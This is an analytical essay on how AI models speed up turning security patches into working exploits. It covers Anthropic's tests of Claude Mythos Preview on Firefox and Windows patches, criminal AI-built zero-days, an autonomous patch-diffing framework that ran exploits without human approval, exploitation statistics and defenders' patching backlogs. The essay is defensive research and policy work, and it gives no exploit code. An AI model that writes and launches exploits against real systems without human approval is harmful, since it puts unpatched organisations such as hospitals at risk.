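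Most flaws have a patch by the time they become public, which gives defenders a head start, but that isn't always enough. A researcher told the makers of Log4j about a flaw in it on 24 November 2021, and they had a patch ready when they announced the flaw on 9 December. Security teams then worked around the clock, and the damage was less than many had feared, but four months later there were still vulnerable systems all over the internet.

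### How fast AI can write the exploit

Lohn and Jackson treated exploits that took no time to write as a hypothetical. Xiao and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, measured how close AI had come to that by June 2026. They gave several Claude models 18 recent security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Claude Mythos Preview produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. Attackers in the CSET model need about a month to reach the same share of flaws.

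Firefox should be close to the best case for defenders, since it downloads updates automatically and only needs a restart. But the fixes in the study appeared in Mozilla's public code a median of 19 days before the release that carried them to users. Until that release, even users who install every update immediately can't get the fix. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* described the same weakness in 2011. Mozilla has since moved its small releases from monthly to roughly weekly.

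Keeping source code secret didn't prevent the problem either. Xiao and colleagues also tested the models on 21 Windows kernel patches, giving them only the compiled program. Mythos Preview built eight exploits that turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine, for about $2,000 each on average. Microsoft's service for updating company computers typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of them, and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of those computers received the update.

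These results don't show that $2,000 is enough for a successful attack. The Windows exploits work only for someone who already has access to the computer, and the Firefox test left out the rest of the browser, including the sandbox an attacker would have to escape. Attackers also have to find victims and avoid detection. Anthropic's best publicly available model at the time, tested with its safeguards off, produced two of the Firefox exploits and none of the Windows ones. But writing the exploit used to be the step that depended most on rare experts, and this ability is unlikely to stay limited to a few models.

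The study also casts doubt on the common practice of deciding what to patch first by how likely each flaw is rated to be exploited. Such ratings reflect what human experts would find worth the effort. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview found a way to trigger 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely.

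### What criminals have done with AI

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computers. The gang planned to attack many victims at once, but its errors in setting up the exploit probably interfered, and Google alerted the tool's maker, which issued a fix. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* says the attack was stopped before it started. The case is good evidence that criminals can now get a working zero-day from AI, but not that anyone has lost money to one.

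The clearest sign of an automated race came in November. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a program Google found on an attacker's server. It continually compared popular web applications before and after each patch, wrote an exploit when it found a likely flaw, and ran the exploit without human approval. Two months earlier, Google had said it hadn't yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems of this kind on real targets.

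The server also held data stolen from victims, so some of the automatic exploits probably worked, though the attacker also had tools for guessing passwords and may have stolen some of the data that way. The attacker seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google has a commercial interest here, since its announcement, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (Google, 2026), promotes a product that defends against such attacks. But Google's researchers also note that AI left to run without limits makes a lot of noise, which for now makes it easier to detect.

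Attacks on PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, had many more known victims. Attackers first exploited two of its flaws as zero-days in late August. Once the flaws were public, security researchers used AI to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, another campaign began that eventually hit hundreds of organisations, and the security company GreyNoise believes those attackers built their exploits with AI too. In one case they took control of the whole network within minutes of getting in. A British business that followed a policy of patching within two weeks could have installed the fix ten days after that campaign began, and only about a third of British businesses have such a policy.

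### Whether more attacks succeed

Individual cases can't show whether attackers are doing better overall. The best count for 2026 is Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026. It covers January 2025 to August 2026 and counts both the flaws that became public and the flaws that attackers exploited. Markovic (2026) gives most of the main figures in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*.

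| Measure | All of 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that attackers exploited | 127 | 141 |
| The same, per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days per month | about 8 | about 11 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk | 28 | 75 |

The number of flaws exploited each month rose by about two thirds. Disclosures rose at roughly the same rate, so the share of flaws that attackers exploit has barely changed. Google puts it at 0.23% for 2026, and dividing the 127 exploited flaws of 2025 by that year's CVE total gives 0.26%. Attackers still do not exploit most of the flaws that AI searchers find.

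Google attributes most of the growth in exploited flaws to N-days and thinks attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches than to look for zero-days. The figures only weakly support attributing most of the growth to N-days. Exploited flaws rose by about seven a month and zero-days by about three, so N-days account for slightly more than half of the increase. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports 22 zero-days in August alone. Without that month, the monthly average for zero-days would be only nine or ten. Zero-days are still rising, however. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 for 2025 and 100 for 2023, the record year. At 11 a month, 2026 would finish with about 130.

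More worryingly, exploited high-risk flaws rose from about two a month to more than nine. Google calls a flaw high-risk if attackers can exploit it reliably and on a wide scale, with serious direct effects and no major obstacle. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that public disclosures of such flaws also rose, from 131 in January to 350 in August, though they remain about 3% of all disclosures.

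AI may be increasing that supply. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes this mainly to researchers pointing AI at important infrastructure instead of scanning everything. An AI agent found one such flaw in a BeyondTrust remote-support program. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week.

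Google's numbers include only exploitation that somebody detected. According to Chauvin, CISA added about 240 flaws to its catalogue in 2025, almost twice Google's 127. Google also knows it is missing many flaws found by AI, because no standard label identifies them and cloud companies often fix them without requesting a CVE number. It calls the exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator, not an established trend.

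There is less evidence on the speed of attacks. The security company Rapid7 (2026) reports that in 2025 the median time between a flaw's publication and its entry in CISA's catalogue fell, while the number of newly published serious flaws that attackers exploited rose from 71 to 146. The Record quotes Google's researchers on a "shrinking gap" between the disclosure of a flaw and its wide use by several groups. But the date of a catalogue entry depends partly on how fast CISA works. These trends also began before Mythos existed, so AI can't be the only cause.

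None of these counts measures harm, because attackers may use one flaw against a single victim and another against thousands. Hive Security (2026) cites Verizon's annual breach report, in which exploited flaws are now the most common way attackers get in, appearing in 31% of breaches. That share could rise because password theft became less common, even if the total number of break-ins stayed the same. A report published in 2026 also mostly covers 2025. PaperCut shows that at least some of the new exploits succeeded widely, but there is no comparable evidence yet that AI has increased total losses. Victims often take months to discover a theft and add up its cost, so any increase would be slow to appear.

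### More fixes than people can install

Microsoft released a record 622 fixes in one month, and a home user gets most of those that matter in one download and a restart. The burden falls on organisations that run many different products, test each update and have to choose when to interrupt their staff. Chauvin writes that such organisations commonly have backlogs of tens of thousands of unfixed flaws, counting each flaw once for every machine that has it, and take several weeks on average to fix one.

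Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose a hospital group has 20,000 items waiting, and its staff clear 4,000 a month while 4,000 new ones arrive. The backlog is stable, and items handled in order of arrival wait five months. If AI searching doubles the number of new items to 8,000 a month, the group has to clear twice as many or the backlog will double in five months. To keep up by hiring, it would need about twice the staff, and other organisations would be looking for the same people.

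If organisations could identify in advance which flaws attackers will exploit, they could fix those first and have very little other urgent work, since only about one new flaw in 400 is on Google's list of exploited ones. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws helps them decide what to fix first, but CISA adds a flaw only after attackers have used it. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), the former CISA director Jen Easterly warns that the time defenders can wait for such confirmation "is shrinking" for common products exposed to the internet.

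Chauvin goes further and expects attackers to end up exploiting every flaw they can. In 2025 there were about 17 critical flaws for every one that CISA added to its catalogue of exploited flaws, and he thinks most of the others went unexploited only because attackers lacked the time. Google's data to August don't yet show this change, since the share of flaws exploited has stayed about the same. But the number of exploited high-risk flaws has risen fourfold, which is some evidence that he may turn out to be right about the flaws most useful to attackers.

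AI-written exploits can also help defenders decide what to fix first. If a researcher sends a software maker a working demonstration with each report, the maker doesn't have to spend days finding out whether the flaw is real. Organisations that install the software can also see which patches are urgent. Chauvin considers this the one clear defensive use of AI that writes exploits.

Some devices never get the fix. Besides the gadgets and industrial machines that nobody updates, Chauvin mentions hardware that developers have stopped supporting and abandoned projects that many systems still use. Factories and hospitals may have only a few scheduled times a year when they can stop a machine to update it.

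### Organisations that were not worth attacking

Many badly defended companies have escaped serious attacks because hackers had better uses for their time. Murphy and Stone argue that it was fairly sensible for "trailing-edge" organisations to bet on this. Many steps of an attack needed a skilled person, and there were far fewer such people than vulnerable companies, partly because legal software jobs pay well. These organisations tend to increase their security spending only after suffering an attack.

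AI can make small targets worth attacking by lowering the cost of an attack. Suppose an attack on a plumbing wholesaler has a 10% chance of earning a gang $20,000, so an attempt brings in $2,000 on average. If an attempt takes $5,000 of a skilled hacker's time, the gang leaves the wholesaler alone. If AI cuts that cost to $500, the gang makes an average profit of $1,500 per attempt, even though the wholesaler's defences and data haven't changed. Chauvin adds that many small targets were probably profitable already, but hackers spent their limited hours on richer ones. In that case, AI could lead to more attacks on small targets just by giving attackers more labour, even if the cost of each attack stayed the same.

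Murphy and Stone also explain why better technology for defenders may not reach these companies. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that heavy investment by both sides eventually favours defence, but that result assumes the defender invests. When a software maker finds another hundred flaws, a company that never installs patches is no safer, and attackers get a hundred descriptions of how to break in. Catching up with the best practice of 2025 would not be enough for a trailing-edge company either, because attackers will have exploits sooner than they did then.

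Small organisations do well where another company handles their security. A wholesaler that keeps its email with Google benefits from Google's security team, and its staff's iPhones benefit from Apple's. Its weak points are the systems it runs itself, such as an old stock-control program or a print server like PaperCut's. Murphy and Stone note that companies which rent services from the technology giants often still have enough software of their own that they need to spend on security themselves.

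AI can therefore make leading companies safer in the same years that it makes trailing ones more exposed. Which effect is larger for society depends on which organisations trail. A few thousand plumbing wholesalers could survive a bad year of attacks, but small hospitals and water companies also run old software with few security staff.

### Whether the head start was used

One remedy is to let defenders use a powerful model before attackers can. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for releasing it first through Project Glasswing.

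Large companies seem to have used this head start well. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in one version of Firefox and fixed them, and Firefox updates install automatically. Open-source projects have done much worse. Aspen Digital reports that by 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they didn't have enough people to design the fixes.

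By November the share patched was about 12%, compared with 14% in May, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the May figure for reports covers only serious flaws. At their average pace since April, about 21 patches a week, maintainers would need around four years to get through the roughly 4,500 remaining reports. They will probably decide not to fix some of these, and the pace may improve. Even after a volunteer project releases a patch, users often can't install it until a company that builds the component into its own product passes it on.

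The head start may also be short. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend at building exploits, so if the trend continued, other models would catch up by about November. Aspen Digital describes work by the engineer Niels Provos suggesting that people could already get close to the strongest models' abilities by adding the right supporting software to other models. Criminals had an AI-built zero-day by May, a month after Glasswing began.

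Early access still looks worthwhile, because without it attackers could have had the same tools on the same day as the maintainers. But paying people to check reports and write fixes would probably have done more good during the seven months than extending the same access to more companies. Sending reports more slowly, as some maintainers asked, avoids overwhelming volunteers but leaves the flaws open for longer, which does more harm than good if attackers are about to find them anyway.

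### Updating automatically and replacing old devices

In the CSET model, faster installation is the best investment. Automatic updates are the main way to achieve it. They need no decision from the user and no security staff, so they help the organisations that Murphy and Stone worry about. Microsoft can already install some Windows fixes without a restart, which removes one of the most common reasons for delay. But the faster an update goes out, the less time there is to notice that it is faulty or that an attacker has tampered with it.

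Lohn and Jackson therefore recommend better patch testing, so that administrators can trust patches sooner. AI can help with that testing, but letting it write fixes and install them without review is much riskier. Patch Day Alert's *The patch window went negative. Now what?* cites a field test in which 5.3% of one tool's automatic fixes broke something that had worked before. At that rate, an organisation that installed 200 such fixes a month would introduce about ten new faults each month. Patch Day Alert is not an authoritative source, but even a 1% rate would be worrying in a hospital.

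Patching quickly also doesn't remove an intruder who has already broken in. In September, attackers were exploiting zero-days in Citrix's NetScaler, a device that controls access to company networks. Charles Carmakal of the security company Mandiant advised customers to look for signs of a break-in before installing the patch, which adds work when they have least time for it.

Devices that no longer get updates need to be removed, or at least disconnected from the internet. The most urgent are "edge" devices such as firewalls and remote-access boxes, which sit between an organisation's network and the outside world. Edge and security devices accounted for 14% of the flaws that attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026, according to Greig, and attackers can reach them without deceiving anybody. Patch Day Alert reports that CISA has ordered civilian federal agencies to finish listing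 their unsupported edge devices and begin replacing them by February 2027, and to remove the last of them by August. Patch Day Alert expects some agencies to miss the deadline because they lack the money.

Private companies have no such deadline, and replacement is hardest to justify when the old machine still does its job. A hospital scanner may work for another ten years after its maker stops issuing fixes. The hospital can move it to a network that the internet can't reach. This costs far less than a new scanner and blocks most automated attacks.
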